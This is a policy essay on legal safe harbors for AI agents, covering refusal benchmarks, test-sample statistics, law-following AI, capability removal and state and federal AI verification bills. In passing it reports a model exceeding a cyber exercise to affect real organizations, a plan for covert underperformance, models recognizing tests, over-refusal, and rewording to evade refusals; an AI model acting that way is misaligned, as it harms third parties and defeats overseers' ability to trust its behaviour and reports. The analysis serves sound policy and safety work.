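Refusing more doesn't necessarily make a model safer. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts, which ranged from harmless targets to dangerous toxins. Refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 best separated the risky prompts from the harmless ones but ranked seventh in overall refusals. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between how often 21 models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). A legislature can therefore reasonably ask that models both refuse harmful requests and answer harmless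 ones, although improving a model at one sometimes makes it worse at the other. Anthropic reports, for example, that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones.

*RefusalBench* uses a measure called Youden's J, which here is the share of risky requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. An agent that refuses everything scores zero. But the measure gives equal weight to the rates of missed harmful requests and wrongful refusals, even though harmful requests are much rarer than lawful ones. Suppose an agent receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. If it refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 10% of the lawful ones, it carries out 10 harmful tasks and refuses 99,900 lawful requests. If it refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the lawful ones, it carries out 50 harmful tasks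 and refuses 9,990 lawful requests. Whether preventing 40 harmful tasks justifies almost 90,000 more wrongful refusals depends on whether the tasks are petty frauds or attacks on hospitals. The legislature should set separate limits for the two errors, with stricter limits for the worst acts.

The agent should also say when it has refused. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, recounts that Anthropic planned to make Claude Fable 5 less effective at some AI research without telling the user, and backed down after researchers objected. A user who doesn't know that an agent is holding back can't appeal or use another tool, and may rely on poor work.

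### What a perfect score supports

Suppose an agent refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test. If its true failure rate is *p*, its chance of refusing all *n* requests in independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a failure rate of 1%, that is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. An agent with a failure rate of 1% or more would therefore pass less than 5% of the time, so the result supports a failure rate below 1% with about 95% confidence. When an agent refuses every request, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of requests.

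A 1% limit on the failure rate allows up to 10,000 failures a year if people send the agent a million harmful requests. The real number may be far lower, since the test only sets an upper limit. Lowering that limit to 100 failures would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. A test that allows one failure needs about 473 trials to support the 1% limit.

The trials also have to be independent. Running 30 requests ten times each gives 300 results, but if the agent responds to each request the same way every time, they carry no more information than 30 trials, and the upper limit is about 10%. Small companies may find it hard to write thousands of realistic and truly different requests, so they would probably need a shared test, which other companies could train on.

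The results of even 300 independent trials apply only to requests like those in the test. A person who gets a refusal can reword the request, split it into innocent-looking parts or try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better, because they learn from each refusal and share what works. Testers who adapt in the same way give a more realistic result, but calculations that assume independent trials no longer strictly apply, because the testers' attempts aren't a random sample.

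Models can also recognize tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe." If a model recognized 270 of the 300 requests as a test and refused them for that reason, a regulator could learn how it behaves in ordinary use only from the other 30. The upper limit would again be about 10%, and nobody would know which 30 they were. Test requests based on real incidents may be harder to recognize, and the company can check its logs for harmful tasks the agent carried out after release.

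Refusal rates are still worth measuring, mainly because a low rate can show that an agent isn't ready for release. An agent that carries out 60 of 300 plainly criminal tasks clearly isn't. But passing a refusal test shouldn't entitle a company to a legal finding that its agent is safe.

### Law-following AI

Refusal tests also miss harm that nobody requested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Internet access was on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. A duty only to refuse harmful requests wouldn't apply here, because there was no harmful request.

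O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose a broader duty in *Law-Following AI*. They argue that an agent should be loyal to its user only within the law, and that developers should design it to refuse illegal actions even when the user orders them. They contrast this with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would hurt the user. Their case is strongest for government, where an official might refuse an unlawful order that an obedient agent would follow, and where legal immunities often block lawsuits. They are unsure how far the duty should extend outside government or which laws it should include, but they prioritize the core of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law over more specialized rules.

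Basing refusal requirements on existing law suits a safe harbor because legislatures have already written much of the list of what an agent must refuse. A company wouldn't have to invent an ethical code, and a court could judge whether the agent complied. In a discussion of O'Keefe's earlier post *Law-Following AI 1*, a reader objected that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. That may be true, but a plaintiff could show that an agent broke a statute much more easily than that it went against a human preference.

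A more basic difficulty is that laws bind people and companies, and an agent is neither. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares placing duties directly on agents with asking whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. The essay favors the first approach, partly because agents will do things no human could, such as copying themselves and working with the copies. A safe harbor can use the second for now, because its condition falls on the company. It is easy to imagine a person breaking into a computer or emptying someone else's bank account, so the human comparison works for those acts.

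Refusal requirements are harder to set where the law is unclear. Amazon and Perplexity have spent months in court over whether an agent may enter a website against its owner's wishes, and an agent can't settle that question while shopping. It often can't check the facts either, such as whether the account it is opening belongs to its user. O'Keefe and colleagues are themselves open to letting agents take some legal risk. Agents should therefore be required to refuse only acts that are clearly crimes given the information available to them. In doubtful cases, the company can have the agent ask or stop.

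A state should name the particular state and federal crimes that its safe harbor covers. An agent that obeyed every country's laws would spread the strictest country's rules to everybody else. In October 2026, for example, China proposed export controls that would restrict AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). American companies use such tools to fix their own software. Some countries also outlaw political speech that others protect. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. A company could obey a stricter foreign law without losing protection, but a foreign order to commit a listed crime wouldn't excuse the company.

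### Removing the knowledge instead

A company can also try to make an agent less able to do harm, so that less depends on refusal. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that UK and US government testers had found that the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, helped with offensive hacking without objection.

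Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking skill had grown as a side effect of training, through security material in the general training data and security tasks in later reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding work. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. A version trained with the security material and tasks exploited 90.5% of the flaws within three attempts, and the released version exploited 81%.

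Removing hacking skills doubled the share of flaws that the new model couldn't exploit, from 9.5% to 19%, so its score fell from 90.5% to 81%. But *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the score of its predecessor, Kimi K3, as 33.3%, so the new model still gained almost 48 points. People who are very good at writing software already have most of the skills needed to break it, and the same seems to be true of models.

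Removing a model's skills has the advantage of being harder to undo than training it to refuse. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing, usually with little effort, but restoring missing skills takes suitable data and more work. Developers of closed models can use the method too. Breunig quotes Anthropic's statement that it limited Claude Fable 5.2's gains in some AI research skills during training, leaving it at about the level of Claude Opus 5.5 in those areas.

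Removal also takes the skill away from defenders, including vetted ones, and does little against crimes that need only ordinary abilities, since an agent that can write a polite email can write a fraudulent one. Its effect is also hard to check, because that requires a second version of the model without the removal. Moonshot had one, but a small developer may not be able to afford it. A safe harbor could accept removal as one of the precautions open to developers of open-weight models, if they publish a comparison like Moonshot's. It shouldn't treat removal as a substitute for refusal in an agent that a company runs itself.

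### The free-speech objection

If a company keeps its legal protection only while its system declines to say certain things, the government is in effect rewarding silence. Critics of conditions on Section 230 worried that websites would delete lawful posts, but refusal requirements would keep the words from appearing at all. Letting companies decline the safe harbor doesn't fully resolve this concern. In 2013, the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving federal AIDS funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the government can't always use a benefit to control what people say. Courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects AI output, but people who read it have their own right to receive information.

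There is a strong objection to requiring AI agents to refuse whole topics. A company worried about losing protection over "dangerous information" might block questions about drugs, weapons or viruses from nurses, novelists and researchers. *RefusalBench* shows how often some models already refuse lawful scientific requests.

The free speech objection is much weaker against a duty to refuse acts, because many computer tasks are, in the words of *Law-Following AI*, "better understood as actions, not content generation". American law also lets governments punish fraud and threats even when people commit them with words. In 2001, a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but still upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

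For emails, posts and code, which fall in between, the statute should define what an agent must refuse by the harmful act, not by the subject or the opinion expressed. "Sending messages that impersonate a real person to obtain money" is a workable category, while "producing misinformation" would invite officials to decide what is true. Under the first wording, an agent could explain such scams to a bank's staff and draft a sample for their training, but would have to refuse to send one to a customer.

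## Setting the standard and deciding who checks compliance

For spending limits, stop controls and refusals to become legal conditions, a statute must specify how closely a company has to follow these practices and who decides whether it did. Legislatures have made both choices in laws on data breaches, anti-terrorism products and children's privacy, and several are now making them for AI.

### Three ways to write the condition

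For the approval step that failed in the egg purchase, a statute could itself require the agent to get the user's consent before any payment above a stated amount. It could instead name an outside standard on approvals, for example one from NIST, the federal agency that publishes voluntary technical guidance. Or it could require reasonable care and let a jury decide whether the approval step was good enough.

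A fixed list of required practices gives the most certainty, because the log shows whether the agent asked for approval, but it also goes out of date fastest. Security rules used to make people change their passwords every few months. In 2017, NIST advised against this because people responded by choosing weaker passwords. If a statute had made those changes a condition of legal protection, companies would have had to keep requiring them until the legislature changed the law. Approval prompts could also turn out to be a poor safeguard, given that Claude Code users approved nearly all of them.

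An outside standard can be updated without a new statute, but if the law automatically adopts every future version a private body publishes, a court may object that the legislature gave away its lawmaking power. Naming a dated version in the statute avoids that objection, but that version can become outdated. Many standards are also hard to fail. Under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, organizations are supposed to identify, measure and manage their risks, but they decide how much risk to accept. Two companies could both follow it even if only one made its agent ask before spending money.

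A standard of reasonable care doesn't go out of date, but it leaves the whole dispute to trial. It also adds little in a negligence case, since a company that took reasonable care should win without a safe harbor.

A drafter can combine a statute, agency rules and negligence law. The statute would list the few duties that an outsider can test in minutes. An agency would set the amounts and test methods by rule, with a grace period for each new version of the rule. Anything nobody can yet specify would stay under ordinary negligence law, outside the safe harbor.

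### What earlier safe harbors achieved

| Law | Condition | Who checks | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio's data-breach defense (2018) | A written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework | A court, after a breach | Affirmative defense to tort claims over the breach |
| SAFETY Act (2002) | An anti-terrorism product that meets federal criteria | The Department of Homeland Security, in advance | A liability cap, or a presumption that defeats most claims |
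| Children's privacy programs (under a 1998 law) | Industry guidelines approved by the FTC | A private program that the FTC supervises | Treatment as complying with the federal privacy rule |
| Texas's AI law (in force since January 2026) | Finding a violation through, for example, internal review while substantially following a NIST AI framework or a similar one | The state attorney general, then a court | No liability under the act for that violation |

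Ohio's law names several acceptable frameworks, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and gives companies a year to adapt when one changes. A small company can have a simpler security program than a large one. But nobody checks compliance in advance, so a company finds out whether it "reasonably conforms" only after someone sues it, and it may need expert witnesses to prove that it does. The law doesn't protect companies from contract claims.

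Utah adopted a similar defense in 2021 and Iowa in 2023. Utah denies it to a company that knew of a threat and didn't act within a reasonable time. That exception is a useful model for agents because faults will often show up early in their logs. Connecticut's 2021 law and a 2025 Texas law for businesses with fewer than 250 employees protect companies only from punitive damages. The Texas law requires little of the smallest businesses beyond basics such as password rules and staff training.

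Companies don't register for these defenses, so there is no count of how many rely on them. In eight years, no prominent court decision has depended on Ohio's defense, and no good evidence has emerged that it reduced breaches. But most breach cases settle, and the defense may lower the amounts companies pay.

There is better evidence that companies use the SAFETY Act. Congress passed it after the September 11 attacks, when makers of security products feared that one failure could bankrupt them. If the Department of Homeland Security approves a product, the Act caps the seller's liability at a set amount of insurance. A higher level of approval, certification, adds a presumption that the seller isn't liable, which a plaintiff can overcome only by showing fraud or willful misconduct in the application. The department has approved hundreds of products and services, including security plans for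 sports stadiums. This suggests that companies will submit to a demanding review if the loss they fear is large enough and the protection is strong.

Courts have barely tested that protection, which applies only if the government declares that an attack was terrorism. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, the hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, sued more than 1,000 victims, arguing that it was protected because it had hired a certified security company. It settled for $800 million before any court decided the question. Attacks are also too rare to show whether approved products work better. An agency that approved AI agents would have more evidence, because agents often make small mistakes.

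The children's privacy programs are the closest precedent for private verifiers of AI, and their record is poor. A company that joins a program and follows its guidelines counts as complying with the federal rule, and the program must review each member every year. In 2014, the FTC charged that TRUSTe, which ran one of the programs, had skipped promised annual reviews more than 1,000 times across its privacy seals. Another program, Aristotle, left the FTC's approved list in 2021 after the agency's staff warned that it might not be monitoring its members properly. In a 2018 study, Irwin Reyes and colleagues tested 5,855 free Android apps for children. More than 200 came from developers that a program had certified, and the researchers found no clear sign that these apps treated children's data better than the rest.

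Texas's AI law gives a company a defense if it discovers its own violation through testing, feedback from others, or an internal review. Internal review counts only if the company also follows NIST's AI framework. The law is often described as a safe harbor for following NIST, but that alone isn't enough. The defense rewards companies for looking for problems, but it protects them from little liability. The act mainly bans building or using AI with the intent to do certain harmful things, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Someone injured by an agent would sue under other law, where the defense doesn't apply. The act has also been in force for less than a year, which is too short to show how well the defense works.

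### Who can check an agent

The company knows its own agent best and can test it every day at little cost, but it has a financial reason to believe favorable results. Cox in effect certified its own compliance, and its policy looked fine until BMG obtained its emails. Self-checking is good enough for facts that leave evidence an outsider can inspect later, such as whether a spending limit was switched on, but not for judgments such as whether monitoring works well.

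A private verifier can inspect a company before anyone is hurt, and it can hire specialists at salaries that a state agency can't match. But the company usually pays the verifier, which creates a conflict of interest. An agency doesn't have that conflict and can compel answers, but it may be short of staff, and slow approval is a problem for software that changes every few weeks.

Courts review an agent only after it has caused harm and somebody has sued. But they are the only checker a victim can turn to without anybody's permission, and the plaintiff's lawyers are paid to find what the company missed or hid. Making a verifier's certificate final would remove this check. A verifier can reasonably decide in advance whether a type of agent meets the standard, but a court should still decide whether the conditions held on the day of the injury, because the company may have changed the agent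 after certification, for example by removing an approval step.

### How California's SB 813 lost its defense

The first AI version of California's SB 813 was the most ambitious attempt to tie AI liability to private verification, but later versions were narrower (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced the plan in 2025 by replacing the bill's original text, which covered how long occupational therapists must keep their records. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and certification would have been an affirmative defense in suits for personal injury or property damage.

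An amendment reduced the defense to a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules for the certifiers. A later rewrite removed the presumption, renamed the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs), and put them under a new state commission. By June 2026, the commission's job was to write two sets of standards, one for complying with state law and an advanced one for companies that went well beyond it.

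The commission was then dropped as well. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that no seven people could know enough about AI in health care, finance, transportation and every other field, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final text gives the commission's work to the state's Government Operations Agency, advised by working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The Senate approved this version 37–0 on August 30, 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9. CIO Dive reports that he signed it together with a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

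The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) keeps one sentence about injury suits, which says the fact that a company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A company can tell the jury about its audit, which a judge would probably have allowed anyway. The plaintiff can use the audit too, because the sentence covers an audit that "has been performed", whatever its result. California therefore has a rule of evidence that may help either side, rather than a safe harbor for verified AI.

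Even that rule may have no effect for some time. It covers only audits under "a standard identified under this chapter". The abolished commission would have published such standards, but the agency's main duty is to publish criteria for choosing verifiers. The law takes effect on January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to finish. No company has to hire a verifier, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make a company liable.

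Legislators won't learn much from the verifiers' annual reports either. The reports must summarize the verifier's methods and any changes in its funding or governance, but they don't have to include how many systems failed or what harm the approved ones caused. If California ever wants to attach real protection to verification, it will need that information first.

### Ohio's stronger presumption

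Ohio's HB 628 would give verified AI much of the legal protection that California dropped. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, the attorney general would license each verifier for specific risks and, if the verifier wants, for a specific part of the market. If a verified system injures someone or damages property through one of those risks, the court would presume that the defendant isn't liable. Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* lists two committee hearings in March 2026.

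To rebut the presumption, the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than the usual "more likely than not". She must prove that the company did one of a few listed things, such as acting recklessly, misleading the verifier, hiding a newly discovered risk or ignoring a correction, and that this caused the injury.

Ordinary carelessness isn't on the list. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent cancels an urgent appointment because its developer chose a cheap design, which the verifier knew all about and accepted. The patient could prove that the design was careless and still lose, and she would bear the loss from the verifier's mistake unless she had grounds to sue the verifier. The presumption is also against liability as a whole, so it would block a strict liability claim that California's presumption of reasonable care would not have affected. Fowler would have kept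 whatever claim he had, because the bill covers only personal injury and property damage.

The Ohio Legislative Service Commission, which estimates the effects of bills, expects HB 628 to affect very few lawsuits in the near term because the technology is new. That is a reason to worry less about the bill this year, but the presumption would still apply once agents became common.

### Smaller steps in Virginia and Connecticut

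Virginia decided to study the idea first. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* gives companies no protection, but it directed a legislative commission to report by November 1, 2026, on whether a system of independent verifiers is feasible. The commission had to consider what the system would cost and whether anyone can measure the relevant risks, as the Ohio bill assumes.

Connecticut will run a trial under a law that its governor signed in May 2026. The state's consumer protection department can approve up to five organizations to verify compliance with state AI and privacy laws (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), and a policy institute will evaluate the results. BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, gives the starting date as July 1, 2027.

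An earlier draft of the Connecticut law also had a safe harbor for businesses that use AI. According to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), businesses that followed guidelines the department had approved would have received some protection from the state's privacy and unfair-trade laws, and a chance to correct violations. Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* also describes this program, but as part of the enacted law. Drafts of the bill differed a good deal, so anyone who wants to copy the program would need to check the act itself.

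A pilot with five verifiers could show how often two verifiers disagree about the same agent, what an assessment costs a small firm, and how often verifiers miss faults that the state plants. It can't show whether verified agents cause fewer serious accidents, because there will be too few accidents to compare. Connecticut should collect the pilot's results before its legislature considers any wider protection.

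### Verification without a safe harbor

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House, would require verification instead of offering legal protection in exchange for it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies its strictest rules only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. These developers would have to hire a federally licensed verifier and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. They would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

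The verifier would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the developer at the same time so the developer couldn't bargain over them first. It would look only at catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Nearly all the harms that a safe harbor for agents would address, such as an unwanted purchase or a deleted inbox, are far smaller and fall outside the bill.

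No provision protects developers from lawsuits, but verifiers are immune from all claims over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The immunity makes some sense, because a small firm could hardly insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. However, it leaves a careless verifier with little to lose except its license.

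The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, and that generally applicable laws would survive. A voluntary system like SB 813 would probably survive too, since it imposes no obligations on developers, and Ohio's presumption might as well. A state law requiring catastrophic-risk audits would conflict with the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to this override of state law and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers. Such a channel matters a lot for verification, because employees often know what a company didn't show its auditor.

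### Verifiers paid by the companies they assess

A verifier that rejects a client's agent may lose that client's business. Suppose, with invented figures, that a verifier has 20 clients who each pay $100,000 a year. If it rejects an unsafe agent, the client goes elsewhere and the verifier loses $100,000. If it passes the agent, there is a 2% chance that the state finds out and revokes its license, which would cost it a year's fees of $2 million. The expected loss from passing the agent is therefore $40,000, which is less than the loss from rejecting it. If the state rechecked enough of the verifier's work to raise the chance to 10%, the expected loss would rise to $200,000, and the verifier would do better financially by rejecting the agent.

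The best evidence that this happens, and that better rules can reduce it, comes from factory pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

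The experiment changed several things at once, so a drafter can't tell from it which of them mattered most. It also concerned pollution, which had an agreed limit and an instrument to measure it. It is still better evidence than anything available on AI auditors, but none of the AI measures follows it. SB 813 lets clients pay verifiers market rates as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. That prevents direct payment for a favorable result, but a client can still hire a more lenient verifier the next year. The Assembly committee quotes a proposal from Anthropic for government money or a pooled fund, which would come closer to the Gujarat design. A state could move toward that design by charging every company in the safe harbor a fee and assigning verifiers itself.

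Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813 and has promoted this kind of verification around the country, answers that competition can work if verifiers are accountable for the systems they approve, and that a verifier should lose its license if those systems do harm. Fathom says it takes no corporate donations, so it isn't speaking for the companies, although it is clearly attached to its own idea.

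Verifiers should in principle be accountable for outcomes, but Ohio's version is too blunt. The attorney general must revoke a verifier's license if one system it verified causes a material harm of the type it was meant to prevent, unless the public interest calls for a chance to fix the problem. Suppose each client has one verified system, with a 2% chance of causing such a harm in a year. A verifier with five clients would have about a 10% chance of facing revocation that year, and one with 50 clients about 64%, even if both did equally good work. The presumption applies only if the verifier is licensed at the time of the injury, so one client's accident could also leave the other 49 unprotected. That would tempt an attorney general to find that the system hadn't caused the harm.

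The FRONTIER Act handles this better. A verifier can keep its license after a client falls short if the verifier had identified the failure and recommended an adequate correction, and the client ignored it. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems in writing. It may also lead them to make very long lists of recommendations, mostly to protect themselves, so the regulator would have to watch for verifiers that warn about everything. For ordinary agents, which cause many small harms, a state could compare each verifier's incident rate with those of others assessing similar agents, and investigate the outliers before revoking any licenses.

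### Immature standards and inexperienced officials

Business groups told California legislators that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent", with no settled procedures or professional rules for auditors. The Assembly committee took this as an argument for the bill, since somebody has to create the rules before there can be a profession. That reasoning is fair for a bill that sets up an institution, but weak for one that offers legal protection straight away, because victims would bear the losses while the rules and the profession were still developing.

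Disagreement over what to measure is often harder to resolve than disagreement over the measurements. The committee cites ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The investigation found that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, but the software's maker answered that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Both sides had a point because they were using different definitions of fairness, and a more careful audit couldn't have settled which definition the law should use.

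The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness. Its verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two honest verifiers could disagree completely about that, and elected officials should decide it. Ohio would have each verifier propose its own definition of acceptable risk, with measurable targets, for the attorney general to approve. The targets would be easier to check, but verifiers could compete by proposing lenient ones, and rechecking their audits would not catch this.

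King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, so that methods can keep up with the technology. This is a good argument for frontier models, whose dangers are still poorly understood. It is weaker for a shopping agent, because a statute can require the agent to stop at its spending limit and anyone can check whether it does. A safe harbor can therefore start with conditions that are this easy to check and add others as reliable tests become available.

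TechNet, a technology trade group, objects that rules could differ between states. A company that sells one agent nationwide might face conflicting "best practices" in California, Ohio and Connecticut. States could reduce the problem by accepting each other's assessments where the tests are the same, and SB 813 already requires its agency to let companies reuse equivalent audits where practicable. Neither step would help if the states disagreed about what the agent should do.

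The objection about officials' skill is hardest to answer at state level. In Ohio, the attorney general would have to find that "every element" of a verifier's plan is adequate. Once licensed, the verifier could change its methods by giving notice, and the attorney general would have six months to object, during which agents can change several times. An office without engineers would approve whatever verifiers submitted, and the public would see that the state had licensed them.

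Officials can check the verifiers' work without being better than them at everything. They can buy a copy of an agent, give it 50 planted tasks and compare the results with the verifier's report. A few engineers could do this, and federal testers at CAISI already run far harder tests on frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would create a senior post for AI security in the Commerce Department and allow expert panels to advise on licenses. It would also require yearly reports from Congress's audit agency on whether the verifiers are independent. A state that can't afford its own small testing team shouldn't license verifiers. It would do better to accept only conditions that a court can check from the company's records.

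### Audits as a measure of safety, and their cost

Critics, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argue that audits are a weak proxy for harm and cost startups too much. The firm invests in AI startups and would benefit from lighter rules, but the point about harm is sound. Auditors examine policies, test results and samples, and a company can improve these without reducing the harms the public cares about, such as emptied accounts and deleted files. An agent with a perfect score on a refusal test could still fail thousands of times, and the certified children's apps did not do clearly better than the others.

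If audits reveal little about harm, legislators shouldn't give much legal protection for passing one. That is a strong objection to Ohio's presumption but hardly affects California's rule, which lets the jury decide how much weight to give an audit. Audits are still useful because, unlike lawsuits, they can find faults before anyone is hurt. A verifier can also come closer to measuring harm by drawing random samples from the action logs, counting confirmed incidents per million tasks, and making unannounced return visits.

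The cost objection depends on the company's size and on what it must pay for. A $100,000 assessment is 10% of revenue for a startup with $1 million in sales, but 0.01% for a company with $1 billion. A startup can skip voluntary verification, but a large competitor that is verified then has legal protection the startup lacks, and customers may notice. Large developers sometimes support audit requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic backed an Illinois bill, SB 315, that would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire outside auditors. They may think it is good policy, and they can also afford audits more easily than most developers.

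Exempting small companies altogether, as that bill and the FRONTIER Act do, makes sense for a duty, but under a safe harbor an exempt company would get protection without meeting any conditions. Size is also a poor guide to danger, since five people can build an agent that moves money for thousands of customers, so the conditions should depend on what the agent can do. A startup whose agent only books haircuts could qualify with automated tests and a signed statement, and could rely on an assessment of the platform it builds on. If the same startup gave its agent access to customers' bank accounts, it would need an outside verifier, however few people it employed.

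## Deciding how much protection to give and when it is lost

After choosing the required practices and who will check them, a drafter has to decide what legal protection a company gets in return. Two recent bills, the federal RISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444, offered developers a lot of protection and required fairly little of them. Both made immunity conditional on publishing safety documents, and both have gaps that a drafter can learn from.

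### The RISE Act and licensed professionals

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025) in June 2025. It covers errors that an AI product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. Before releasing the product, the developer must publish a model card, which describes its training data, test results, intended uses and limitations, and a model specification, which sets out how the developer wants it to behave. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures. It can redact trade secrets from the specification only if they are unrelated to safety, and must explain each redaction in writing.

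In return, the developer is immune from civil liability for the product's errors, unless the developer was reckless or engaged in willful misconduct. It can also still be sued under state law for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

All of these conditions concern disclosure, and none requires the product to be safe. A developer that published a warning that its agent sometimes confuses two drugs with similar names would be immune when the agent did so, unless a court found the release reckless. The bill's premise is that a professional who knows about a weakness can guard against it. Haykel notes that the professional would then be legally responsible.

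That is reasonable for a tool that drafts a letter for a lawyer to read before sending, but less so for an agent that renews a clinic's prescriptions overnight, because the doctor may see a mistake only after the patient has taken the pills. The patient could still sue the doctor, but would generally have to prove that the doctor was careless. If the doctor had sensibly relied on the documentation, and the developer was careless but not reckless, nobody would compensate the patient.

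The bill also gives the developer 30 days to revise its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material type of failure. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for harm that happens after the deadline and that the missing update proximately caused. The developer is still immune for harm on day 20, even if it had known of the fault since day one and warned nobody, as long as its silence wasn't reckless. An agent that renews 1,000 prescriptions a day would renew 30,000 in those 30 days. Because the period for a failure begins only when the developer "discovers" it, a developer that doesn't look for failures has more time.

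### Illinois's shield for mass harm

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, dealt with much larger harms. The bill, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have protected developers of the largest models from liability for "critical harms". These were the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model had to cause or materially enable the harm either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

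To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on its risk assessments at release. It also must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

The size threshold has the strange result that a developer can owe less for causing more harm. If its carelessness injures people whose losses average $1 million each, it could owe $99 million for 99 victims but would owe nothing for 100. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* suggested the reverse, with full protection for smaller harms and only a presumption of reasonable care for the largest.

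The wording on human intervention is just as odd when applied to agents. If an agent shut down a power grid while its operator was properly supervising it, the harm would fall outside the definition and people could sue the developer, but if nobody was supervising it, the developer could claim the shield. A safe harbor for agents should encourage oversight, and this one gave the developer a reason to argue that nobody had been supervising the agent.

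The conditions were also weak after release. A developer's protocol had to describe how it would monitor any model it deployed itself, but the shield didn't depend on whether it did that monitoring. A developer could skip both documents if it didn't reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. It could also redact trade secrets without giving reasons.

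A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's requirements for general-purpose models, or by letting a federal agency test its models, whether or not they passed. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI had urged California's governor to adopt this kind of recognition the previous August.

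### OpenAI, Anthropic and the fate of SB 3444

In April 2026, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the bill, arguing that inconsistent state rules could create friction without making AI much safer. According to PPC Land (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company supports such approaches because they focus on what matters most, reducing serious harm while keeping the technology available.

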